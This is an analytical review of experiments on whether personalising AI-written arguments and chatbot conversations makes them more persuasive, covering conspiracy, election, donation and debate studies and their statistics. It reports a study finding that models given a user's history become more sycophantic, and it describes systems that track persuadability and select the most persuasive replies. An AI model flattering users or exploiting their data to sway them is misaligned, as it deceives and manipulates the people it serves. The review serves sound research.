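In Study 1, only the instruction to avoid evidence and argument clearly weakened the effect. Conversations in that condition averaged 0.7 specific empirical claims, compared with about 13 in the other conditions. The model instead used analogies, stories and appeals to sympathy for the people affected by the events.

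None of the listed conditions had the model argue against a theory without the participant's account. The abstracted-summary condition removed the participant's evidence only from the sentence that the participant rated, while the model still received the full account and conducted the same conversation. This condition is a good check on the outcome measure. Together with the belief-first condition, it makes it unlikely that the fall in belief was an artefact of the question.

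Results from concise conversations offer indirect evidence about the value of the person's account. These conversations contained a third fewer factual claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), with no detectable loss of effect. Costello and colleagues consider this consistent with the possibility that the right counterevidence matters more than the amount. If so, an account of someone's reasons would be valuable because it helps the model choose which evidence to present. However, the same result would follow if a few standard rebuttals worked on nearly everyone who believed a given theory. The model might then not need the account, since it can probably guess, for example, that someone who doubts the moon landings will bring up the flag.

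In Study 1, 584 people whose belief had fallen gave explanations for the change that the researchers could code, and these overwhelmingly mentioned tailored facts, evidence and logic. But none of them had seen an untailored version of the argument, so they could not know whether it would have convinced them too.

The single message kept an estimated 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect (credible interval 58 to 101 per cent). A single message can draw on an account written beforehand but cannot respond to anything said later. Most of the effect therefore does not depend on adapting during the conversation, at least when the model has the reasons from the start. To measure how much the reasons contribute, researchers could compare a single message tailored to them with one from a model given only the theory the participant believes. In a conversation, participants would soon give the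 second model their reasons anyway, and the difference between the two conditions would shrink.

Such a test would need more people than these studies had. Each comparison in Study 1 had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the original treatment's effect. A comparison with a similar-sized group without the account would probably not have detected a much smaller difference.

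### Tests that withheld the personal information

Costello, Pennycook and Rand also worked with Lin, Czarnek and others on election experiments that did include a non-personalised condition. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, models argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, candidates in Poland's 2025 presidential election. The researchers compared their standard conversation with a non-personalised version, a version without facts and a "non-specific" version.

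In the standard version, people who talked to a model supporting Trzaskowski were 9.5 percentage points more likely to choose him than people whose model supported Nawrocki (confidence interval 4.5 to 14.4). The corresponding effect for Nawrocki was 6.3 points (2.2 to 10.3). Neither effect differed significantly between the standard version and any other version, including the non-personalised one, but the estimates are so imprecise that the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

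The results for turnout were different. Among people who already supported Trzaskowski, the standard pro-Trzaskowski conversation raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points. The effect was 5.2 points lower in the non-personalised version (confidence interval for the difference −9.4 to −1.0), enough to eliminate it. But it was also 3.6 points lower in the version without facts, a difference that narrowly missed significance, and 6.0 points lower in the non-specific version. All three comparisons use the same standard group, so if chance made its effect unusually large, all the alternatives would look worse. The standard conversation also had no detectable effect on turnout among Nawrocki's supporters. These results are a reason to repeat the test, but they are weak evidence that personalisation mobilises voters.

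A far larger sample points to a small effect. In the first of their British studies, Hackenburg and colleagues personalised conversations by giving the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and the average gain over all their methods of personalising was the 0.43 points reported earlier. That result may not carry over to conspiracy theories. The British participants answered questions about a political issue that the software picked at random, and some may have written down whatever came to mind. Participants in the conspiracy studies chose a theory they found convincing and described the evidence for it. The researchers also excluded anyone who did not describe such a belief, including 1,828 of the 3,988 people recruited for Study 1 of *Just the Facts*. Stated reasons should be most useful when they are specific and open to factual challenge, and the conspiracy studies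 selected for both. No one has tested whether giving the model such reasons would produce a much larger personalisation effect.

### What a conversation history contains

People also reveal their views to chatbots outside experiments. Several chatbots now have a memory feature that stores information from earlier conversations and adds it to the model's input in later ones. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 people who donated their data. Users had explicitly requested only 4 per cent of the 2,050 entries. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the entries. Fifty-two per cent contained psychological information, such as the user's emotions, desires or beliefs, and 28 per cent contained personal data as European law defines it. Health information appeared in the memories of 35 per cent of participants.

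One example is an entry recording that a user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. A questionnaire could uncover that fear only if its designers thought to ask about it and the person was willing to answer. Such worries appear in a chat history because the person wanted help with them. The history also shows how the person usually writes and asks for things. *Promptile* (2026), for example, uses people's past prompts to recover strategies they can reuse.

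A conversation history can also show how someone reacted to earlier attempts at persuasion. *MERIT* (2026), a memory system for persuasive conversations about insurance, is designed to store this information. It summarises each past conversation, estimates how persuadable the customer is, and tracks how well each strategy worked from turn to turn and how the customer negotiated. Before replying, it retrieves the eight most relevant lessons from past experience. A survey profile contains no such record, because a person who has just filled in a questionnaire hasn't yet argued with the model.

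A regular user's past conversations with a model may influence persuasion in two ways. They provide the model with information about the user, and they give the user experience of the model's advice, which may raise or lower their trust in it. Researchers who recruit strangers for a single session can insert an invented history into the model's input, but they cannot give participants the months of contact that would normally have produced it. Experimenters can isolate the effect of the information by recruiting regular users and switching the memory on for only some of them, since both groups then have the same relationship with the model.

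### Experiments with memory

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates the effect of a real conversation history on persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies used one-off situations, such as rating a single message, and that only one study in its review explicitly personalised the persuasion.

The closest experiment is about advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In one group, the model received a summary of the participant's earlier sessions. In another, it received a description based on an intake survey, which took participants a median of 26 minutes. A control group used a model that retained nothing from one day to the next.

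Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them more willing to take advice. After the first session, advice uptake was 0.34 points lower in the memory group than in the control group, and 0.39 points lower in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them before any rapport exists. This explanation doesn't fit the memory group, whose model had no earlier session to draw on that day but had the same personalisation instructions as the survey group's model. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may account for the lower uptake. The instructions could account for most of it in both groups, since the two differences were nearly the same size. Advice uptake then rose in all groups, and the survey group caught up over the following days.

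After the fifth session, participants completed a task in which the model suggested unusual uses for a household item. Neither kind of personalisation increased the number of impossible suggestions they accepted. The memory group accepted 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions than the control group (*p* = 0.027), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. Even if the difference is real, accepting a plausible suggestion is different from changing one's mind on a contested issue.

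The design does help to separate memory from familiarity. Participants felt closer to the model by about 0.15 points a day, and closeness grew no faster with memory than without it. Over five days, repeated contact seems to have built the relationship whether or not the model remembered anything. A longer trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, also varied access to the chat history. Access made no difference to how appealing people found the model or to their social and emotional health, but people who shared a history with the model were more inclined to see it as a friend than as a tool. Neither experiment had the model argue for a position.

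Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied how users influence models. They collected two weeks of real interactions from 38 users and measured how readily models agreed with the user. A memory profile produced the largest increases in agreement, including 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study does not directly show whether users change their minds, but it suggests that a model with a user's history may be more reluctant to contradict that user. In a persuasion experiment, that reluctance could make the model less persuasive and hide any benefit from better-chosen arguments.

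Some models in the same study also became more agreeable when they received invented context unrelated to the user. An experiment that compares a model given a long history with a model given none may therefore detect the effect of extra text rather than the effect of personal information. A third group, whose model receives somebody else's history of similar length, would help to separate the two effects.

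### Obtaining and using real histories

Researchers outside the AI companies can't look up someone's conversations, but users can share them. The donors studied by Dash and colleagues requested copies of their ChatGPT data under European data-protection law. For *Promptile*, participants exported their own histories, and the researchers anonymised them and kept roughly the latest month. This left between 41 and 594 prompts per person, with an average of 192. In a persuasion experiment, a "with history" condition would therefore give the model very different amounts of information about different people.

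Consent also affects who takes part, because people with embarrassing or distressing conversations may refuse. The donors had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use, which excludes occasional users. Anonymisation protects those who agree, but it can remove the names, places and circumstances that make a history worth testing. The logs may also describe friends, partners or colleagues who never consented. The comparison suggested above would require giving one participant's log to another participant's model, which might reveal its contents.

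Participants should be able to withdraw their data, which is harder once a model has summarised it. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) found that a condensed version of a history could retain a preference the user had asked the system to forget. Researchers would have to delete the information from the original log and then regenerate the summary.

People may also behave differently if they know that the model has their history. If the logs were written before the study, participants at least did not censor them because of it, but during the experiment they may look for signs of what the model knows or resist arguments that seem to exploit it. Earlier results on disclosure are inconsistent. In *Sensed but Not Told*, the advantage of body signals shrank after participants learned about the sensors, while the warnings tested by Carrella and colleagues did not remove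 the advantage of targeted advertisements. Akbulut and colleagues reduced such reactions by presenting their intake survey as an eligibility check, then explained its use at the end and offered to delete the data. That approach is harder to defend when the data are months of private conversations. The alternative is to tell every participant that the model may receive their history and supply it for a random half. Both groups then have the same suspicions, although the result applies only to people who have been told.

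Invented histories avoid these difficulties, and *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* used nothing else: a model generated its personas, conversations and questions. They suit tests of whether a system can find a fact in a long log. For persuasion, their weakness is that a generated history can't contain more about a real person than the information used to generate it. Let *P* be a participant's survey profile, *H* a history that a model writes from that profile alone, and *R* the participant's response to some argument. Then

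*I*(*R*; *H*) ≤ *I*(*R*; *P*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The generated history can thus be no more informative about the response than the profile was. It may contain an account of a worry or an old quarrel, but unless these were in the profile, the model has made them up, and an argument built on them may miss the person altogether. A real history has no such ceiling, because the person supplied its contents. If an experiment with generated histories finds no benefit over a profile, real histories may still provide one.

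## Checking that the model used the information

The information researchers give a model about a person can influence that person only through the text the model writes. A null result may therefore mean either that the tailoring did not persuade or that the model hardly tailored its text. Critics argued the latter about the GPT-4 messages in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts.

Attitude scores alone can't settle such a dispute, because both explanations predict the same scores. Researchers also need evidence about the messages, which is easy to collect if their software stores each message with the exact prompt that produced it. They can then check the stored prompts for simple faults, such as a blank where the participant's age should have been.

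### Comparing the texts

Researchers can begin by comparing tailored messages with generic ones on the same issue. These will usually differ even if the model ignores the profile, because a model that receives the same prompt twice usually writes two different texts. Comparing two generic messages on each issue shows how much difference to expect without tailoring. If a tailored message differs from a generic one by no more than this, the profile has had no visible effect on the text.

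Counting words is one way to measure the difference. Islam used odds ratios to find words that models favoured for one group. Suppose "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages for men and 10 of 600 in messages for women. After adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, the odds ratio is (26/476) / (11/591), or about 2.9. Islam gives 2.47 for these counts, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A ratio of 1 would mean the word was equally common in both sets of messages.

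A clear difference shows that something in the prompt changed the text, but that may have been the tailoring instructions rather than the profile. Researchers can test this by generating some messages with the tailoring instructions but no facts about the reader. A difference also doesn't show that the changes suit the reader, since a model can adapt its text to a mistaken idea of what someone likes.

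Texts that look the same are harder to interpret. Salvi and colleagues compared what GPT-4 wrote in debates with and without personal information about its opponent. They measured length, readability, pronouns, emotional words and signs of analytical thinking, among other features, and found no meaningful difference between the two conditions. In an interview with Dolan (2025), *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*, Salvi concluded from this result that GPT-4 had changed what it argued rather than how it argued. For example, it presented universal basic income to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

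This is plausible, because software that counts pronouns and emotional words would probably give similar scores to an argument about growth and one about inequality. But a few examples don't show how often GPT-4 changed its arguments, and it may have made little use of the profile in most debates. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each of the three stages, which left little text in which to detect a change of style.

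The advantage may also not exist, since Salvi and colleagues have withdrawn their claim that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. The interview took place before that correction.

Other researchers could test Salvi's explanation because the debates are publicly available. They could list the arguments in GPT-4's opening statements on each topic, then check whether Republicans and Democrats received different arguments more often when the model knew their party. The opening statements are the best place to look because the model was not yet responding to its opponent's arguments.

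### Matching messages to their recipients

A stricter check is to show a judge one participant's profile and two messages on the same issue, one written for that participant and one for somebody else, and ask which was written for the participant. A judge who guesses will be right half the time. In 100 independent pairs, a guessing judge would get 60 or more right less than 3 per cent of the time, so a score of 60 is fairly good evidence that the messages contain information about their recipients.

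This test is more demanding than asking whether a text looks adapted, as *Sensed but Not Told* did, because a model can sound attentive without adapting its text to anyone in particular. However, the judge's task is trivial if a message begins "As a retired teacher, you will know", which shows only that the model copied a fact from the profile. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with such phrases blanked out.

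A classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) can check thousands of messages. Simchon and colleagues used an algorithm to check their generated advertisements, then repeated the check with Meta's Llama 2 and reached similar conclusions. A second model is a sensible precaution, but models trained on similar text may share the same stereotypes. If one model writes a message for someone who is open to experience and another classifies it that way, the two models reflect similar assumptions about what open people like. Researchers would need to measure how open people respond to find out whether those assumptions are right.

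The ideas may often be poor. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave models and crowdworkers a debate and a description of someone who had read it, and asked them to predict whether that person ended up agreeing with the proposition, disagreeing or undecided. GPT-4 was right 44.4 per cent of the time and the crowdworkers 39.9 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. In a related task, predicting people's positions before they read the debate, a conventional machine-learning program trained on other voters' answers reached 58 per cent, compared with about 43 per cent for GPT-4. The descriptions evidently contained useful information that GPT-4 did not pick up.

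These were models from 2023, and matching a message to its recipient should be easier, because the writer was trying to suit a particular person. Even so, a failure to match may reflect a poor judge rather than an untailored message. Including some messages that a person has heavily tailored helps to distinguish the two. If a judge can match those messages but not the model's, the model probably did little tailoring.

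### Asking the recipients

Researchers can also ask participants whether the message seemed to be written for someone like them, or whether it addressed concerns they actually have. The second question is more useful, since a message can seem personal without addressing the person's concerns. Either question may make people suspicious if it comes before the attitude questions. If it comes afterwards, people may say that the message suited them because they found it convincing. The answers are therefore informative only when compared with those of people who received a generic message or one written for somebody else.

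A model may use the profile and still get low ratings for fit. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 never to mention a reader's attributes directly, so if it followed the instruction well, readers might not have noticed any tailoring. In Google DeepMind's five-day experiment, participants noticed the personalisation but were no more willing to take the model's advice, so high ratings for fit don't prove that tailoring persuades.

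Asking the writer how far a text was adapted to its reader is less useful when the writer is a model. In the first study of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, human writers rated how far they had adapted each post to the reader's gender, age and other attributes. Researchers can put the same questions to a model, but its answers may describe adaptations that do not appear in the text.

### Length, claims and quality

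A profile can make a message more persuasive without making it suit the reader better. If the profile lists a doctorate, for instance, the model may cite more evidence, which might persuade anybody. The profile also makes the prompt longer, which may produce a longer answer. The personalised condition then does better because its messages contain more information, and generic messages with as much information might have done just as well.

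In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, while the personalisation effect was 0.43 points. If the association were causal, personalisation would need to add only about 1.4 claims per conversation to produce the whole effect. This doesn't show that personalisation worked this way. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing rhetorical strategies that also differed in other ways, and in *Just the Facts*, conversations with a third fewer claims were not detectably less persuasive. But it does show how closely the conditions have to match when the effect of interest is less than half a point.

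A difference in the number of claims can also hide a real benefit of tailoring. Suppose a generic message of 200 words makes eight claims, while a tailored message of the same length spends 50 words on the reader's situation and makes only six. If each claim is worth 0.3 points, the tailored message loses 0.6 points. If its better fit adds 0.6 points, the measured effect of tailoring will be zero.

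Researchers can reduce the problem by setting the same word limit in both conditions and asking for a similar number of claims, but they then have to check that the messages match. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims with GPT-4o, whose counts correlated 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. This agreement is good, but a model might still count remarks about the reader as claims, which would inflate the number in tailored messages only. Human checkers should therefore count the claims in a sample from each condition, without knowing which condition each message came from. To compare quality, blind judges should also rate the messages for accuracy, clarity and grammar. If they rate how convincing a message is, their ratings may reflect how well it fits them personally.

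Texts of equal length can still differ in content. In the donation study, every post had to fit within 280 characters, yet GPT-4.5's posts used longer words and more moral language than those by human writers. The analysis compared human writing with model writing, so it does not show whether personalised and generic posts differed in these ways.

Correcting for an imbalance by adding the number of claims to the statistical analysis can introduce bias, because that number is partly a result of the personalisation. In a conversation, it also depends on how long the participant keeps talking, and people who enjoy the conversation may be both more talkative and easier to persuade. Comparing conversations with equal numbers of claims could then mean comparing different kinds of people, which would undo the benefit of random assignment.

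Whether extra claims are a flaw depends on the question. A campaign that wants to know whether buying personal data will win more votes doesn't need to know why the data help. But researchers who conclude that messages persuade better when they suit the reader have to rule out that the messages were just more informative.

### Messages written for somebody else

False personalisation partly addresses this problem. A falsely personalised message is written with the same instructions to tailor the text as a personalised one, but the profile describes a different kind of person from the reader. If people respond better to messages written for them than to messages written for others, the model has probably used the information in a way that matters to readers.

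The donation study included all three kinds of message. After exclusions, it had 658 participants in Study 1 and 642 in Study 2, all from the United States. The researchers sorted them into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six social media posts on one page, each appealing for a different cancer research charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and humans wrote the other three, with one personalised, one generic and one falsely personalised post in each set. Each participant could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it between themselves and the charities.

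The instructions for generic and personalised posts were identical, except that the personalised version described the audience and asked for a suitable tone, language and message. For false personalisation, the researchers reversed the profile, so that an older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, received posts written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In Study 1, personalised posts raised more money than falsely personalised ones, by 0.09 standard deviations (*p* = 0.013), but had no detectable advantage over generic posts (0.02 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.04 to 0.08). In Study 2, the average personalised post received 13.7 per cent of the bonus, or 1.37 cents, compared with 1.11 cents for a generic post and 1.10 cents for a falsely personalised one. The advantage over generic posts was 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). The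 two intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with the same small gain.

The researchers suggest that personalisation worked better in Study 2 because of the human writers. In Study 1, these were students and graduates with training in behavioural science, who wrote for many kinds of people. In Study 2, members of the public wrote for people like themselves and could win a bonus for successful posts. But this can't explain any improvement in GPT-4.5's results, because Study 2 reused the posts GPT-4.5 wrote for Study 1. When those posts were analysed alone, personalised appeals did not do significantly better than generic ones in either study (*p* = 0.765 and 0.059). The evidence that a profile helped the model raise money is therefore weaker than the combined result suggests.

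The shared bonus may also have exaggerated the difference. If a participant gives a personalised post a tenth of a cent that would otherwise have gone to a generic post on the same page, the gap between the two grows by two tenths of a cent, but the total donated stays the same. A charity that personalised its appeals might therefore raise less extra money than the 0.26-cent difference suggests.

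To see why the choice of comparison matters so much, suppose that matched messages raise 52 cents, generic ones 50 and mismatched ones 45. The difference between matched and mismatched messages is 7 cents, but a fundraiser who switches from generic to matched messages gains only 2. The other 5 cents are the harm done by the wrong message:

matched − mismatched = (matched − generic) + (generic − mismatched)

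7 = 2 + 5

The table shows this example alongside results from Study 2. Engagement is the average of participants' responses, scored as 1 for a like, 0 for neutral and −1 for a dislike.

| Outcome | Personalised | Generic | Falsely personalised | Personalised minus false | Personalised minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented donations (cents) | 52 | 50 | 45 | 7 | 2 |
| Donations, all posts (% of bonus) | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
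| Persuasiveness rating, GPT-4.5 posts (1–7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Engagement, GPT-4.5 posts (−1 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

Participants rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, but 0.38 points more persuasive than its falsely personalised ones, which were written for other people. The model had therefore evidently tailored its posts. Without the falsely personalised posts, the researchers could not have ruled out that GPT-4.5 had ignored the profile.

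The donations follow a different pattern. In Study 2, falsely personalised posts raised almost exactly as much as generic ones, so either comparison gives nearly the same result. The researchers conclude that false personalisation can be worse than none. The ratings and engagement scores for GPT-4.5's posts support this, but falsely personalised posts did not raise significantly less money than generic ones in either study.

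An experiment that compares only matched and mismatched messages, as most of the personality experiments did, can't separate the benefit of a matched message from the harm of a mismatched one. A difference of 7 cents could equally come from matched messages that raise 48 cents and mismatched ones that raise 41, where a generic message would have raised 50. Tailoring would then do harm even when the profile was correct.

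The size of the difference also depends on how wrong the false profile is. Reversing the profile makes the mismatch as large as possible, whereas a profile drawn at random from the 24 groups would match the recipient on nearly two of the four attributes on average. In the simulation by Simchon and colleagues, replacing the worst match with the best persuaded 11,405 more people out of 100,000, over four times the gain from correcting the median mismatch. A reversed profile is best for detecting whether the model tailored its text at all, while a random one better shows what happens when a campaign mixes up its records.

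False personalisation equalises length and style only if the same profiles appear equally often in both conditions. Islam found that models wrote more forcefully for men than for women, so a woman who receives a message written for a man may receive a more forceful one. If forceful messages work better on everyone, this will make matching look less beneficial than it is for women and more beneficial than it is for men. Researchers can balance such differences by swapping profiles within pairs of participants, so that each profile is used once as the correct one and once as the false one.

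### Tailoring that people notice

A model can also use the information too openly. Someone who reads "as a 61-year-old conservative without a degree, you will appreciate" may wonder how the writer knows and resist the argument. Such a message would pass every check that the model used the profile, but could persuade less than a generic one. If some readers like being addressed this way and others resent it, their reactions may cancel out in the average.

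The evidence on this is indirect. The lower uptake of advice after the first session of the DeepMind experiment may be due to a sense of intrusion or to the model's instructions. Carrella and colleagues found that pop-up warnings did not cancel the advantage of targeted advertisements. But people who see a warning learn only that an advertisement may be targeted, whereas people who read an openly tailored message see what the sender knows about them. They might dislike such a message even if they tolerate an advertisement with a warning.

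No published experiment seems to have varied only how openly a message uses a profile. A study could give the model the same facts and ask for the same arguments in two conditions, but have it name the reader's attributes in only one of them. Adding a generic condition would show whether either version is worth using. After the attitude questions, participants could rate how intrusive the message felt, which would help explain a poor result for the open version.

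## Choosing what the personalised model is compared with

Researchers can use a falsely personalised message to check whether a model tailored its text, but no campaign would choose to send one. The realistic alternatives to a personalised model are doing nothing, employing a person, sending everyone the same message, or using a chatbot that has no information about people before they start typing. Experimenters can compare the personalised model with any of these, and each comparison measures a different effect.

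| Comparison | Question it answers | What differs apart from the profile |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion | How far does the personalised model move people? | The arguments and the attention they draw to the issue |
| Human persuader | Would a model change more minds than a person? | Speed, knowledge, style, and people's feelings about talking to a machine |
| Best single message | Does it pay to send different messages to different people? | Nothing, if both strategies draw on the same tested messages |
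| Generic static message | Does a profile help a model write a letter or an advertisement? | Nothing, if the personalised version is also static |
| Generic chatbot | Does a chatbot persuade better if it knows about people in advance? | Nothing at the start, but the generic chatbot learns about people as they talk |

### No persuasion or a human persuader

What a control group does during the session affects what the comparison measures. In the first round of the British studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, 4,782 members of the control group talked to a model about a harmless subject such as cats, homework or phones, and another 1,125 were in a static version of the control condition. Comparing persuasive conversations with harmless ones removes any effect of simply chatting to an AI, leaving the combined effect of the arguments, the conversation and any profile.

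A human comparison is useful to a campaign considering replacing its volunteers with a model, but the result depends on which humans take part. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, the human persuaders were paid survey participants who typed under time limits and argued for randomly assigned sides. Trained canvassers might have done better. Salvi and colleagues found no sign that people argued less persuasively for positions they didn't hold. Participants who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI about three times out of four, while those who debated a person did no better than guessing. The comparison therefore includes any effect of believing that one's opponent is a machine.

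### The debates with GPT-4

The debate experiment varied whether a participant's opponent was a person or GPT-4, and whether that opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. In the published version, each of the four resulting conditions had 150 debates, five on each of 30 propositions. The 600 debates involved 900 people, because half were between two people and half were between one person and GPT-4.

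Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before they learned which side to argue. They then had four minutes for an opening statement, three to answer their opponent and three for a conclusion, and rated the proposition again afterwards. The researchers reversed the scale where necessary, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. In the 2024 working paper, people who debated another person moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position, while people who debated personalised GPT-4 moved an average of 0.14 points towards it. The gap of 0.36 points is 9 per cent of the scale's four-point range.

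The published headline of 81.2 per cent higher odds is the same kind of gap in a different unit. If we paired each person who debated personalised GPT-4 with someone who debated a human, and left out pairs who ended up agreeing equally with their opponents, the person who debated GPT-4 would agree more with their opponent in 64.4 per cent of the remaining pairs, and the other person in 35.6 per cent. Dividing 64.4 by 35.6 gives about 1.81, or 81 per cent higher odds.

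The 81.2 per cent increase for GPT-4 is in the odds, not in the number of people persuaded. If 30 per cent of those who debated a human finished with a rating of 4 or 5, the odds of such a rating would be 30/70, or 0.43. Raising them by 81.2 per cent gives 0.78, which corresponds to 44 per cent of people.

Finding out what the profile contributed requires looking at the other conditions. The working paper compared each condition with debates between people who had no profile of each other. It had 820 participants because some human debates had not yet taken place.

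| Opponent | Difference in odds | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81.7% | +26.3% to +161.4% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +21.3% | −16.7% to +76.6% | 0.31 |
| Human with a profile | −17.4% | −46.1% to +26.5% | 0.38 |

GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than humans when it had a profile of its opponent, but not when it didn't. This doesn't show that the profile made the difference, because a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect. The interval for GPT-4 without a profile extends to 76.6 per cent, so GPT-4 might have had almost all of its lead without knowing anything about its opponents.

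The right test compares the two GPT-4 conditions. The odds with a profile were 1.817 times those for human opponents, and the odds without one were 1.213 times those for human opponents. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.50, so the profile came with 50 per cent higher odds. The human debaters cancel out, as a control group does when a personalised model is compared with a generic one. Salvi and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison in the working paper, but the corrected estimate for the published data is not statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.07.

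Checking whether the two intervals in the table overlap cannot replace this test, because both intervals include uncertainty about the same human debaters. If those debaters happened to be unusually weak, both of GPT-4's leads would be too large, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

The working paper also claims that GPT-4 exploits personal information far more effectively than humans do. Neither personalisation effect tests that claim by itself; the effect for GPT-4 (odds 1.50 times as high) has to be compared with the one for humans (0.83 times as high). The humans also had to read the profile and think of a way to use it within the same few minutes, as the researchers acknowledge.

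The wording of the original abstract may have encouraged misreadings. Its key sentence first mentions that GPT-4 had personal information, then gives the 81.7 per cent, and only at the end explains that the comparison is with human opponents. Anyone who misses the ending will take the number as the effect of the personal information, as *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* did with the published figure. The working paper makes a similar mistake when it says that Simchon and colleagues found tailored advertisements slightly more persuasive than generic ones, since their generated advertisements had no generic version.

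### The best message for everyone

Even a proper generic baseline may be easy to beat. A campaign with several messages can test them all and send everyone the one that works best on average. If personalised messages can't do better than that, the campaign had no reason to collect personal data. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) applied this standard in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*. According to Argyle and colleagues, the study combined message tests with machine learning to select messages that were more persuasive to particular demographic groups. They list it among those with "more muted and conditional results" for microtargeting.

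An invented example shows why the standard is demanding. Suppose half the audience is under 40, and tests of three messages give these persuasive effects in percentage points:

| Message | Under 40 | 40 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A campaign that sends A to younger people and B to older people moves everyone by 6 points. That is 2.5 points more than picking one of the three messages at random, which would yield 3.5 on average, but only 1.5 more than sending B to everyone, which yields 4.5. The remaining point comes from avoiding weak messages, which doesn't require personal data. If B had been the best message for both groups, targeting would still have beaten a random choice, but not the best single message.

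Researchers should choose the most persuasive messages using one set of participants and measure their effects on another. Chance makes some messages look more persuasive than they are, and the message that scores highest is likely to be one of them. Targeting is especially prone to this error because researchers choose a separate message for each group, using data from fewer people.

Hackenburg and colleagues took a similar precaution when they estimated how persuasive AI would be if its user combined the best model, strategy, training and personalisation setting. They used predictions from one part of the data to pick the most promising conversations in another. Those conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Personalisation was one of the four factors combined, so the 6.5-point gain is weak evidence of how much it helps.

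In most experiments with language models, the generic baseline is a single text that the model wrote from a single prompt, which makes it closer to message A than to the winner of a contest. The eight strategies in the British studies give an idea of how much a sender could gain by testing prompts instead of collecting data. For example, the gain from telling models to rely on facts and evidence was about five times the personalisation effect. A campaign could do both, but a personalised message that beats one from a mediocre generic prompt might still lose to one from a good generic prompt.

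### Chatbots that adapt without a profile

The same British studies give the most precise estimate of how much personal information adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways.

Study 1 added the participant's initial score and written reasons to the model's prompt in a random half of conversations. The added text also included instructions to tailor replies to these reasons and a reminder to make people who already agreed with the position agree even more. Because of this reminder, the two halves may have differed in how hard the model pushed as well as in the information it had.

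In Study 2, the researchers also trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, roughly half of which came with information about the participant. This information now included nine more items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the initial view, and how important the issue was to the person. The researchers again randomised whether the trained model received such information about the person it was talking to.

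The third method, in Studies 2 and 3, used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the persuading model drafted 12 replies in Study 2 or 20 in Study 3, and the reward model selected one to send. The researchers randomised whether the reward model had the personal information. This comes close to the standard set by Tappin and colleagues, because even without personal information the reward model selects the reply it predicts will be most persuasive.

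The table shows the personalisation effect, in percentage points, in each part of the studies. The researchers themselves trained the "open" models for ordinary conversation, but used the "commercial-style" models as their developers had trained them.

| Study | Models | Extra training for persuasion | Personalisation effect (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Open | None | 0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
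| 1, first conversation | Commercial-style | None | −0.06 (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| 1, second conversation | GPT-4o | None | 0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| 2 | Open | None | 0.25 (−0.43 to 0.93) |
| 2 | Open | Successful conversations | 0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) |
| 2 | Open | Reward model | 0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| 2 | Open | Both | 0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
| 2 | Commercial-style | None | −0.20 (−1.55 to 1.16) |
| 2 | Commercial-style | Reward model | 0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
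| 3 | Commercial-style | None | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.42) |
| 3 | Commercial-style | Reward model | 0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

The overall figure of 0.43 points is an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates:

pooled effect = Σ(*d* / *s*²) / Σ(1 / *s*²)

where *d* is each estimate and *s* its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance if the experiment were repeated. GPT-4o's second conversation supplies about 28 per cent of the weight.

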